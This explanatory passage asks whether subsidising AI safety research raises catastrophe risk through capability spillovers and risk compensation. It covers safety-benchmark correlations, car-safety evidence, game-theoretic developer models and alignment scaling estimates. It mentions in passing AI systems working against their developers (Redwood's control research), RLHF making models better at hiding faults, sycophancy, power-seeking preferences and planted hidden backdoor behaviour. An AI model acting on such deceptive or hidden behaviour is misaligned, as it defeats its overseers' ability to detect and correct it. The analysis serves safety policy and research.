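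A funder should be wary of studies with few models. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. When they drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compared capability and robustness in ten models and could not establish a relationship either way.

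Safety scores have two further problems. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores, but only because the companies' filters blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect the public, but the scores are no evidence of how the models themselves would have answered. A model can also score well because it is too weak to complete harmful tasks. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, counts a harmful task that the agent attempts and botches as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored near the bottom on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score.

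### Measuring the spillover of one project

Even a perfect correlation between safety scores and capability across models wouldn't show that a particular grant advanced capabilities. Models differ in size, training data, developer and release date, while a research project usually changes one thing. A new technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by making it more honest without making it more accurate, even though TruthfulQA scores correlate with accuracy across models. A project on jailbreaks could also produce a training trick that speeds up capabilities, even though jailbreak resistance correlates only weakly with capability.

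*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) gives an example of how such correlations arise. It tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, better general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. Removing each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03. Some models and some languages did better on both tests. Wang and colleagues found something similar with developers. Models of similar capability from different companies had different safety scores, and within a single company the link between capability and safety averaged near zero.

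Researchers can find out what a project did by running an *ablation*. They train two versions of a model that are identical except that one uses the new method, and test both for safety and general ability. The calculation in the earlier example uses the differences between the two versions, such as 15 points of safety and none of ability for model B. Researchers should repeat the training several times, because random variation between runs can be as large as the method's effect.

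Many safety methods add an extra round of training, which may account for some of any improvement. The comparison version, trained without the safety method, should therefore spend the same amount of compute on ordinary training. Testing one model before and after it gets the safety method, as Huang and colleagues did with reasoning models, takes less compute but can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of longer training.

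Ablations also miss spillovers that appear outside the test. Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on deliberately distorted pictures. It lowers accuracy on normal pictures and takes considerably more computation, so a before-and-after test would show a negative spillover. *X-Risk Analysis* notes that other researchers later used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. Another team, which studied whether agents in text adventure games behave morally, modified a common software library to make GPT-2 run faster. The team disclosed this as a small contribution to capabilities, which a comparison of test scores would not have detected.

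### Rules a funder could use

The easiest check is to compare the project's result with that of a stronger existing model. If the stronger model gets the same safety score without the new method, the project has probably found a slower way to get a gain that ordinary capability progress will bring anyway. This would catch a case like model C before anyone runs an ablation. A funder can ask for this comparison in the application, along with the correlation between capability and whichever safety test the applicants plan to use. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting that correlation when publishing any new safety test.

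A funder could also adapt the worksheet in *X-Risk Analysis*. It requires researchers to explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and to describe one way it could speed up capabilities or bring dangers forward. They also tick a box if the work helps with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions. RLHF researchers would have had to tick that box, and Kim and Kumar probably would too for their work on needless refusals. A ticked box needn't disqualify a project, but the funder can use it to decide where to ask for measurements.

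The weakness of any such form is that applicants fill it in themselves. Ren and colleagues note that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. If a funder penalises spillovers, grant holders also have a reason not to look for them. It would help to choose the capability tests before the project starts and to pay someone else to run them. Ablations on large models are expensive, and results from small models can be misleading. RLHF hurt the performance of only the smaller models in Bai and colleagues' tests, so a university team working with small models might report a safety tax where a company would find none.

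A rule against all capability gains could also favor methods that few developers use. Adversarial training for image classifiers would pass easily, but most real-world classifiers don't use it because it reduces accuracy and raises costs. Funders should also be cautious about small differences in safety scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety tests, found that 79 percent reduce safety to pass or fail and ignore how severe a failure would be. A method that prevents ten rude answers can therefore score better on these tests than one that prevents a single dangerous answer.

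### The NSF's exclusion

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals run with two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

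The rule excludes model C, whose safety gain comes from better general performance, but not model D, whose developers improve safety directly and get a large capability gain as a by-product. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a forum post that announced the call, describes the rule more broadly, as excluding research with high capabilities externalities. An applicant proposing RLHF could have argued that its safety gain came from human judgments of behaviour and not from accuracy, and the proposal might well have passed.

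The rule also relied on reviewers' judgment of work that nobody had done yet. Applicants had to describe the system's components, give a rationale, set out a safety plan, and explain how they would validate their safety claims. NSF returned proposals that lacked any of these sections without review, and it required larger projects to include experiments on an actual system. But it did not ask for a capability baseline. Grant holders had to file annual and final reports on accomplishments, participants and publications, but not on capability gains. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards, and unless grant holders volunteered the figures, their reports would not show whether the exclusion had worked. Requiring capability tests before and after the project would have been a modest addition to the validation section.

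NSF also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries. Ren and colleagues reported the following year that resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with general capability, which suggests that the exclusion ruled out some work that was unlikely to be capability research presented as safety research.

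## Does cheaper safety lead developers to take fewer risks?

Even if the NSF's exclusion had worked perfectly, so that every grant paid for research that made AI systems safer without making them more capable, developers could still have undone the gain by taking more risks. A company that was holding back a strong model because it was dangerous might release it once someone made it less dangerous. Economists have argued for fifty years about whether people behave like this, mostly using evidence from cars.

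### Cars and racing drivers

In 1975, Sam Peltzman studied the safety rules that the US government introduced for new cars in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists these as seat belts for every occupant, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, windshields that resist penetration, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. The result he was most confident about, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He concluded that the rules protected people inside cars but that more people outside them died. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) makes the milder claim that the evidence broadly fits some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

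Most later studies of ordinary traffic found little compensation. Leon Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited other research that found seat belts and the required designs substantially reduced deaths. His *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes to estimate that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years. The regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no compensation.

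*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the federal road safety agency had estimated. It found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. The strictest laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

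Racing drivers seem to take more risks when their cars become safer. In NASCAR, the American stock car series, researchers can compare the same drivers on the same tracks before and after a safety change. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that safer cars led to more reckless driving. But Sobel told the Insurance Journal (2007) that total injuries would still fall, because the extra crashes didn't fully cancel the extra protection. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, meaning that riskier driving fully offset the added protection.

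Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. This finding matters most for AI because the drivers chose how much risk to take, but some of that risk fell on people who had no say, as it would in an AI disaster.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Philip Trammell suggests that racing differs from commuting because going slightly faster makes a racing driver noticeably more likely to win, while driving recklessly saves a commuter only a few minutes. Fear of a crash is therefore often what holds the racing driver back. Trammell also thinks that studies of ordinary traffic may miss some risk compensation, because drivers take years to notice that their cars have become safer. An AI developer in a race looks more like the racing driver, at least if safety is what limits it.

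### One developer

Trammell's model has a single developer and no rivals. The developer chooses a level of capability, C, which covers both how powerful its system is and how widely people use it. If the system causes an existential catastrophe, the outcome is worth 0. If it doesn't, the outcome is worth C + k, where k is the value the developer puts on life without the technology. The chance of survival, which is one minus the disaster probability, is

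P = e^−(C/S),

where S is the amount of safety work that people outside the developer have done. Survival is certain when C is 0. More capability lowers it, and more safety work raises it if C stays the same.

The developer chooses C to maximise P × (C + k). Per unit, a small increase in C raises the value of success by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of success by a proportion 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it builds nothing.

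The table shows what happens when k is 1. In the last two columns, the developer can't go above C = 3, either because nobody knows how to build anything more valuable or because doing so would cost too much.

| Safety work (S) | Capability, no limit | Survival, no limit | Capability, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
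| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With no limit, all safety work beyond S = 1 makes a catastrophe more likely. This is partly intuitive, since, as Trammell observes, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes. It is more surprising that the risk also rises from S = 2 to S = 4, when the developer has already started building. Doubling S would let the developer double C at the same risk, but it triples C, from 1 to 3, because it cares about C + k, which doubles from 2 to 4. Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots, which makes carrots cheaper, so people buy more of them. Safety work lets the developer add capability with less risk, so it chooses more capability and, in this case, a lower chance of survival.

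The size of this effect depends on k. If k is 0, the developer thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, so it sets C equal to S and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent regardless of safety spending. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. Trammell considers a positive k typical, and in that case safety work lowers the chance of survival.

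The limit on capability changes this. Once S reaches 4, the developer is building the most it can, so further safety work reduces risk. As S increases, survival follows a U shape. It starts high because nobody builds the system, then falls, then rises again because the developer can't respond by adding more capability. Commercial flying is now on the right-hand side of the U, since pilots would gain very little by flying recklessly. The recovery can be slow, though. In the example, survival gets back to 61 percent at S = 6 but doesn't reach 95 percent until S is about 58. A small subsidy that starts in the middle of the U could therefore do harm, while a very large one would help.

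How survival changes as S rises depends on the survival formula. Trammell also offers P = S/(C + S) and says his results hold for it, but the numbers differ. Once S is larger than k, the developer always gains from more capability, so it builds up to its limit. With the same limit of 3, survival drops from 100 percent to about 25 percent as soon as S passes 1, then rises to 40 percent at S = 2 and 57 percent at S = 4. Under this formula, safety work lowers survival when it first makes the technology worth building, and further safety work raises it. A funder would need to know which formula is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured this for AI.

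Developers can also misjudge S. If a developer believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they actually have, it sets C to 2S − k. At S = 2, it sets C to 3 instead of 1, and the probability of survival is 22 percent instead of 61 percent.

A higher probability of disaster doesn't always leave people worse off, because they also benefit from the technology. At S = 4, the developer's expected value is 0.47 × 4 = 1.89, compared with 1 if it builds nothing. Suppose members of the public value life without AI just as much but get only a quarter of the benefit from each unit of capability. Their expected value is 0.47 × 1.75 = 0.83, so the safety work has made them worse off. At S = 8 with the limit, their expected value would be 0.69 × 1.75 = 1.20, so they would gain. A developer's decision to take a risk is weaker evidence that the risk was worth taking for the public when the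 developer keeps more of the benefits.

### Are developers holding back?

All of this applies only if safety concerns are holding developers back. When Trammell published *Notes on risk compensation* in May 2024, a commenter replied that these concerns weren't holding developers back, so safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell mostly agreed that this was true of AI at the time. But he expected it to change once companies could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks, because a developer might then stop well short of what it could build because of the risks.

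His view is persuasive, and it means the case for a subsidy can get weaker as developers become more careful. Whenever a company delays a finished model because it is too dangerous, a safety breakthrough could lead to that model's release. Technical progress can also raise the limit. In the example with S = 8, the limit holds the developer at C = 3, and survival is 69 percent. If the limit rises to 7 or more, the developer goes to 7 and survival falls to 42 percent, the same as with no limit.

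Two other points favour the subsidy. Companies take time to respond to a safety breakthrough, so risk is lower until they release the stronger system. Trammell also notes that safety efforts did some good in most fields where people have measured the effect. He recommends work that greatly improves the safety of a medium-strength system a company already planned to release, without making a much stronger system equally safe. A better filter for today's chatbots might qualify, but a general method for controlling any AI system probably wouldn't.

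The commenter added that much of what people call safety research measures danger rather than removing it. Tests that show a model is more dangerous than its developer thought should make the developer more careful. They also help companies agree about the risk, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to go ahead alone. Trammell agreed that this kind of work avoids the problem.

### What rivals change

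Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modeled competition among several companies, and people can explore the model in the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022). In the model, a company that accepts more risk gets a better-performing system if nothing goes wrong. A safety breakthrough raises the best performance a company can get at every level of safety, and competition pushes companies to use the breakthrough for extra performance, as in the hypothetical case that Modeling Cooperation described.

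A simpler example shows why. Two developers want the same contract, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. If either causes a disaster, both get nothing. With Trammell's survival formula applied to their combined capability, the first developer maximises

C₁/(C₁ + C₂) × e^−((C₁ + C₂)/S),

and the second does the same. Each ends up choosing S/2. Their combined capability is then S, and the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If both halved their capability, each would still win half the time, and survival would rise to 61 percent. But each would then gain by edging ahead, so neither can count on the other to stay back. A single developer would get the contract anyway and would have no reason to take any risk, so in this example competition causes all of the danger.

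Suppose neither developer can go above 1. At S = 1 each chooses 0.5, at S = 2 each chooses 1, and survival is 37 percent both times. At S = 4 the limit keeps both at 1, though they would like to build more, and survival rises to 61 percent. At S = 8 it is 78 percent. Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in the web app, where it calls the limit a *performance boundary*. Small improvements in safety may do nothing, and total safety rises only when alignment is cheap enough for companies to reach the boundary.

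Oddly, safety research may help most when companies don't care much about safety. Careless companies already take as much risk as they can, so they can't respond by taking more, while somewhat careful ones still have room to. Modeling Cooperation concludes that for careful companies, only the largest improvements are guaranteed to make the outcome safer.

The model can also produce a worse outcome, in which total risk is higher than it would have been without the discovery. This happens only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions very restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. Trammell's model is less reassuring, because backfiring is normal in it whenever k is positive and the developer is far from its limit. The two models differ in what the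 developer stands to lose and in how it gains from capability, so a funder shouldn't treat either one as the general rule.

Modeling Cooperation also warns that the boundary may move. If safer methods encourage researchers to develop new technology, companies get room to take more risk, though probably less than if they had started far from the boundary.

### Who adopts a safety method

Careless companies may be the ones a subsidy could help most, but they are also the least likely to adopt a method that takes extra time or money. Safety research could therefore put a more reckless company in the lead than if the research had never been done. Suppose researchers show that models need several more weeks of testing. Cautious developers do the testing and fall behind, while reckless ones skip it. The reckless developers then have the best models, which attract more investment and help build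 the next models, so their lead grows.

This objection is weak against a subsidy that makes precautions cheaper, though it is reasonable against research that identifies new and expensive precautions when no rule makes everyone take them. Suppose a safety method reduces a cautious company's capability by 10 percent a year relative to a rival's. After five years, the company is at 59 percent of the rival's level. If subsidised research cuts the annual loss to 2 percent, the company is at 90 percent after the same period.

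The argument also assumes that caution slows a company down more than it attracts customers. Tsoy's model of the language-model market suggests that firms buying chatbots for their own customers have reasons to want reliable ones, and a company known for safe products may earn more to spend on its next model. Even people who make the argument accept that the leading developers' models have so far been similarly capable, despite the developers' different attitudes to safety. A rule requiring every developer to do the same testing would remove the disadvantage of being cautious.

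### Safety budgets

The developer in Trammell's model reconsiders all its choices when safety gets cheaper, but real companies may decide more crudely. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* uses the idea of a *safety budget*, which is how much usefulness a developer will give up for safety.

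The leaders of a company whose safety staff can threaten to quit might agree to safety measures that slow the company down by up to 10 percent, and let the staff choose which ones. If researchers find a way to do one measure with half the slowdown, the staff can use the time saved to ask for another. The total slowdown stays at 10 percent and risk falls. The company doesn't compensate by taking more risks, because all the time saved goes to safety.

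A company that aims for a fixed level of risk would use all of the savings to increase capability and leave the risk unchanged. Companies would do the same under a law that capped the risk of an AI takeover at some percentage a year, if they were already at the cap. Redwood thinks that companies would make efficient choices under such a law but that governments are very unlikely to pass one. It expects companies to take risks so large that a government which believed the figures would do something much more drastic than set a limit.

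Redwood also describes companies that adopt safety measures to satisfy regulators, worried employees or the public. They will pick the cheapest measures that satisfy those groups, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. A subsidised method could be cheap and very effective but go unused because nobody outside the company is asking for it. Redwood expects some companies to bargain over a budget and others to respond to outside pressure, and thinks its budget model works only for the first group.

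It also argues that capability research can increase the safety budget. Suppose a developer has the same values and beliefs as the people who want safety, but a competitor is close behind. If each gain in capability is worth less to the developer than the last, further gains make it more willing to spend on safety. For example, a developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months on testing without losing its lead, while one only a month ahead can't.

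Redwood adds that this effect is weaker than it looks, because capability advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. The effect is weaker still for a subsidy, because a public funder usually wants developers to share and copy the research. Any extra speed then goes to rivals too, and the lead doesn't grow. The argument also requires the developer to share the funder's priorities, which the case for a subsidy assumes it doesn't. It is a better reason for a careful company to improve its own models than for a government to pay for capability gains across the industry. Redwood's argument covers capability gains in general, and safety research that also improves performance raises further questions.

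### Visible and hidden problems

The models so far treat safety as a single quantity, but a company can see some dangers much more clearly than others. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, makes this distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a "legible" problem, so they are unlikely to allow a system's release until someone solves it. An "illegible" problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may well allow the release with the problem unsolved.

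Suppose a new system has two faults, each with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The company's leaders notice only one and refuse to release the system. If a grant pays for a fix, they release it, and the world faces a 10 percent risk from the fault that nobody noticed. Without the grant, the world would have faced no risk from the system until someone else found a fix. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for preventing existential catastrophe, because it brings the release forward and leaves less time to deal with hidden problems. He thinks that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

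This is a variant of Trammell's misperception case. Fixing the visible fault makes the developer think the system is much safer than it is, so the developer takes more risk than it would if it knew about both faults.

The argument depends on visible problems stopping a release, and several commenters doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a contract of up to $200 million with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competitive pressure would lead companies to release a system even with a demonstrated 20 percent chance of disaster. If the leaders in the example would have released the system with both faults, the risk was 19 percent, and fixing the visible fault reduces it to 10 percent. So the same grant can raise risk or nearly halve it, depending on whether the fault was delaying the release.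 This is again the question of whether developers are holding back, but a funder can ask it about a particular fault and a particular release, which is easier than estimating how restrained a whole industry is.

Dai also considers how Paul Christiano might defend working on visible problems, which is that solving a hidden problem may first require solving a visible one. Christiano believed this when he developed RLHF to prepare for supervising much stronger systems. Dai asks in reply whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter thought the danger was more direct because progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and gave RLHF as the main example. For instance, companies that train a model to please its raters could make it better at hiding its faults.

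If Dai is right, a funder should stop paying for work on a problem once leaders understand it, or at least check whether that problem is what is keeping a company from a release. This is hard for a grant programme because the problems leaders understand are also the easiest to explain to a funder. In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests that it might do more good to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see. A company that believed this would not take fixing the last problem on its list as sufficient reason to release.

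## When does a subsidy still lower risk if the research also improves performance?

In Trammell's model and in the contest between two developers, outside safety work only makes systems safer. Real safety research often improves performance too, as RLHF did, so the grant itself gives developers a stronger system before they decide whether to take more risk. The effect on risk then depends on the size of the safety and performance gains and on how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. Jensen and colleagues model most of this in their paper on the price of computing power.

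### The model

Several developers compete to build one dangerous new technology. Each buys computing power at a price r per unit and splits it between performance and safety. Its performance is

p = B · Xp^β,

where Xp is the computing power it spends on performance, B is how productive that computing power is, and β is how quickly the returns diminish. With β = 0.5, four times the computing power doubles performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because the performance of neural networks follows such curves in experiments. Its safety is

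s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ).

Here Xs is the computing power the developer uses for safety, and A and α play the same role for safety as B and β do for performance. The variable s is the odds that the developer's system causes no disaster. The probability of no disaster is s/(1 + s), so s = 4 means 80 percent.

The last term matters most for spillovers. If θ is positive, a stronger system is harder to make safe. With θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety, and with θ = 0.5 it cuts them by 29 percent. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is negative, higher performance makes safety cheaper, so the two are complements. With θ = −0.5, doubling performance raises the odds of safety by 41 percent. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be low or negative where customers want only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

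The winner's prize is worth 1, and a developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's performance added together. If any system causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer also pays a cost d. Writing σ for the chance that there is no disaster, each developer's expected payoff is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp).

Two equal developers with σ = 0.8 and d = 0.5 would each expect a payoff of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, minus what they spend on computing power. Developers in this model want safety because a disaster would make them lose both the prize and d. But each ignores the harm a disaster would do to its rival and the public, and each gains from a larger share of total performance.

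### Cheaper computing power

The paper's first claim is about a subsidy that developers can use for anything. When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β, and more likely if θ is above it.

Suppose a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Its odds of safety change by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. At θ = 0.5 the odds rise by 41 percent, because the extra safety work outweighs the extra danger. At θ = 1.5 they fall by 29 percent. Jensen writes in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a short summary of the paper, that if safety takes up a growing share of the computing budget as systems improve, making computing power more expensive probably makes the outcome safer. He sees this as another way of saying that slowing AI down may help.

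The claim rests on numerical checks. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model by algebra in general, so they wrote a program that gives each developer a strategy, then repeatedly replaces it with the best reply to the others until the strategies stop changing. They ran it for many combinations of values, focusing on those they thought likely, and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They say that the results are not strict mathematical ones.

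This claim matters even to a funder who wants to pay only for safety, because a developer can easily divert computing power. If a government gives a developer free chips for safety experiments, the developer may move its own chips from safety to performance. If the government can't see how the developer uses all its chips, the grant works like a general discount on computing power, and above the threshold it raises risk. The paper's summary concludes that simply changing the price of computing power isn't an especially promising way to improve safety.

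### Adding a spillover

The extension that follows is this reference's own. Jensen and colleagues did not publish it, and nobody has tested its assumptions on real developers.

Suppose subsidised research raises A by a percent and, as a capability spillover, raises B by b percent, and every developer gets both gains. Combining the two equations above gives

s = (A/B^θ) · Xs^α · Xp^(−θβ).

A and B appear only in the fraction A/B^θ. The spillover also raises everyone's performance, but by the same proportion, so no developer gains on another and the contest is as fierce as before. What is left is the effect of stronger systems on safety. Risk therefore falls if the research raises A/B^θ, and for small gains that happens when

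a > θ · b.

If θ is 0.5, a project that makes safety work 10 percent more productive lowers risk as long as it makes performance work less than about 20 percent more productive. If θ is 2, the limit is about 5 percent. If θ is zero, spillover doesn't affect risk, and if θ is negative, spillover lowers it.

When research makes safety cheaper, developers spend some of the savings on performance. This risk compensation cannot turn a safety gain into a loss if there are two equal developers, θ is zero or more, and each developer has at least a two-thirds chance of avoiding a disaster both before and after the research. What each developer spends depends on how safe systems currently are, so if safety fell back to its old level, spending would return to its old level too, and with the better method that spending would produce more safety than before. Risk compensation does shrink the gain, because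 in this range developers with safer systems spend less on safety and more on performance. It also shrinks the damage when the spillover is too large. If each developer's chance of avoiding a disaster starts below two-thirds, a better method can lead developers to spend more on safety, which adds to the gain.

### A worked example

Take two equal firms with α = β = 0.5, θ = 1 and d = 0.5. Each firm buys computing power until the last unit is worth exactly its price. Working this out for both uses gives a simple ratio: for every unit of computing power a firm spends on performance, it spends 4/(s − 3) on safety. Putting that into the equation for s gives

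s²(s − 3) = 4(A/B)².

The price r cancels out because θ is exactly at the threshold in the paper's first claim, so a general discount on computing power would change nothing here.

With A/B = 10, s is about 8.52. Each firm has an 89.5 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, so the disaster probability is 1 − (s/(1 + s))² = 19.9 percent. I chose these values to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and the 19.9 percent is not an estimate of actual risk.

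Now a government pays 30 percent of the cost of safety inputs. The same money buys 1.43 times as much safety computing power, and since quadrupling that computing power only doubles safety, this is like raising A by 19.5 percent. If both firms kept spending what they spent before, the disaster probability would fall to 17.1 percent. Instead, each firm buys about a third more computing power for safety and about 8 percent more for performance, and spends slightly less of its own money on safety. The probability therefore falls only to 18.3 percent, which means risk compensation cancels about two-fifths of the reduction.

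The earlier contest between two developers had a much bleaker result because capability was free. Safety work changed nothing there until the developers hit a limit on capability. If performance cost nothing in this example, both firms would push it up until s fell to 3, and the disaster probability would be 44 percent whatever the value of A. So it matters a lot whether firms have to pay for stronger systems.

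Safety research with a spillover gives a range of results. All of these use the same two firms.

| Change in A | Change in B | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 19.9% |
| +20% | none | 18.2% |
| +20% | +20% | 19.9% |
| +20% | +30% | 20.7% |
| none | +30% | 22.5% |

When both gains are 20 percent, the firms' products improve but the world is no safer. With a 30 percent spillover, the grant makes a disaster more likely, even though the research makes safety work more productive and a test that held performance constant would confirm this. Without the safety half of the project, the risk would have been higher still, at 22.5 percent. A funder who thinks the capability gain would have come anyway could therefore still defend the grant, but this additionality argument only works if the funder is right about that.

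In the next table, I vary θ and reset the starting value of A in each row so that the disaster probability always begins at 19.9 percent.

| θ | Computing power at half price, for any use | Research that adds 20% to A and 30% to B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 19.9% | 20.7% |
| 1.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% |

The same research project lowers risk in the top two rows and raises it in the bottom two. In the lower three rows, the subsidy and the spillover each change risk only slightly. By comparison, if a disaster costs each firm 2 instead of 0.5, for example because a law makes firms pay their victims, the probability of disaster falls from 19.9 to 12.8 percent with θ = 1 and no research.

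### Will anyone use it?

The condition a > θ · b describes what happens once every developer has the method. Developers also have to want the method, and a performance spillover can make it more attractive to them.

Safety methods often reduce performance, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes such cases. Then b is negative, and the condition is easy to meet when θ is positive. But a firm that adopts such a method alone loses ground to its rival. In the worked example, a firm acting alone would adopt a method that raises A by 20 percent only if it lowers B by less than about 11 percent. If the method lowered B by 15 percent, neither firm would adopt it first, even though adoption by both would cut the disaster probability from 19.9 to 16.8 percent, a better result than any in the first table.

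In this example, firms will adopt a method that adds 20 percent to safety productivity, and it will lower risk, if its effect on performance is between an 11 percent loss and a 20 percent gain. Firms will ignore a method with a larger loss unless a rule makes them all use it. They will adopt one with a larger gain, but it will raise risk.

In this model, firms adopt a safety method even if it has no effect on performance, because they already spend money on safety and the method makes that spending more effective. People sometimes defend spillovers by arguing that companies will only use safety methods that also improve their products, but here a spillover is needed only to offset a safety tax, and any spillover beyond that harms the public. A firm that cared much less about disasters than the two in the model would need a stronger incentive to adopt the method.

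### What is known about θ

Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was far less research on how safety scales with computing power than on how performance does. They relied on the two Anthropic papers on helpful and harmless assistants, in which helpfulness and harmlessness had scaled similarly with model size. They counted this as a reason to think that cheaper computing power might make AI safer, but model size isn't the same as computing power, and safety in those papers mostly meant not giving harmful answers.

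The closest thing to a measurement is in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), which measures how much work it takes to bring models of different sizes up to a fixed safety target. If that work grows as N^e, where N is the size of the model, and the total budget grows in proportion to N, then safety takes a shrinking share of the budget when e is below 1 and a constant share when e is 1. When e is above 1, the share grows until safety takes the whole budget.

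Canale doesn't use the Jensen model, but his exponent e can be written in terms of its parameters. If s is fixed in the equation for safety, the safety computing power a developer needs grows as Xp^(θβ/α). If the budget for performance is also proportional to N, then e = θβ/α, and Canale's threshold of e = 1 is equivalent to θ = α/β.

A funder can therefore apply the spillover condition without knowing α, β or θ separately. If a research project is worth x percent more computing power for safety and y percent more for performance, then for small gains risk falls when x > e · y. Take a method that makes every safety chip do the work of 1.4 chips and every performance chip the work of 1.5. If e is 0.6, risk falls because 1.4 is greater than 1.5^0.6 ≈ 1.28. If e is 1, risk rises because 1.4 is less than 1.5.

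Canale's first estimate reuses another team's data on text classifiers, such as spam filters, trained to withstand deliberately constructed attacks. The classifiers came in eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computing power needed to cut the attack success rate to 10 percent grew as N^0.60, with a margin of error on the exponent from 0.42 to 0.78. As the models got larger, this fell from about 0.3 percent to 0.03 percent of the computing power originally used to train them.

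He then trained open language models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to correct several kinds of fault:

| Fault | Exponent e | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | Scaling helps |
| Stated preferences for power, wealth or survival | 0.48 | Scaling helps |
| Agreeing with the user's views | 0.89, or 0.83 with extra runs | Undetermined |
| Planted hidden behaviour, trigger unknown | No estimate | Undetermined |

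A funder still has good reasons to worry about spillovers, because these numbers may not hold for the leading systems. First, the false-answer result partly reflects where the models started. The largest untrained model already gave few false answers, so it had little left to fix, and when Canale changed the target to halving each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57. Second, the exponents rise with model size. Fitted only to models with at least 7 billion parameters, they are 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for stated preferences, and at 72 billion the curves suggest about 1.15 and 0.99. The margins of error at 72 billion are so wide that they include almost every value that would matter (0.04 to 2.34 for false answers).

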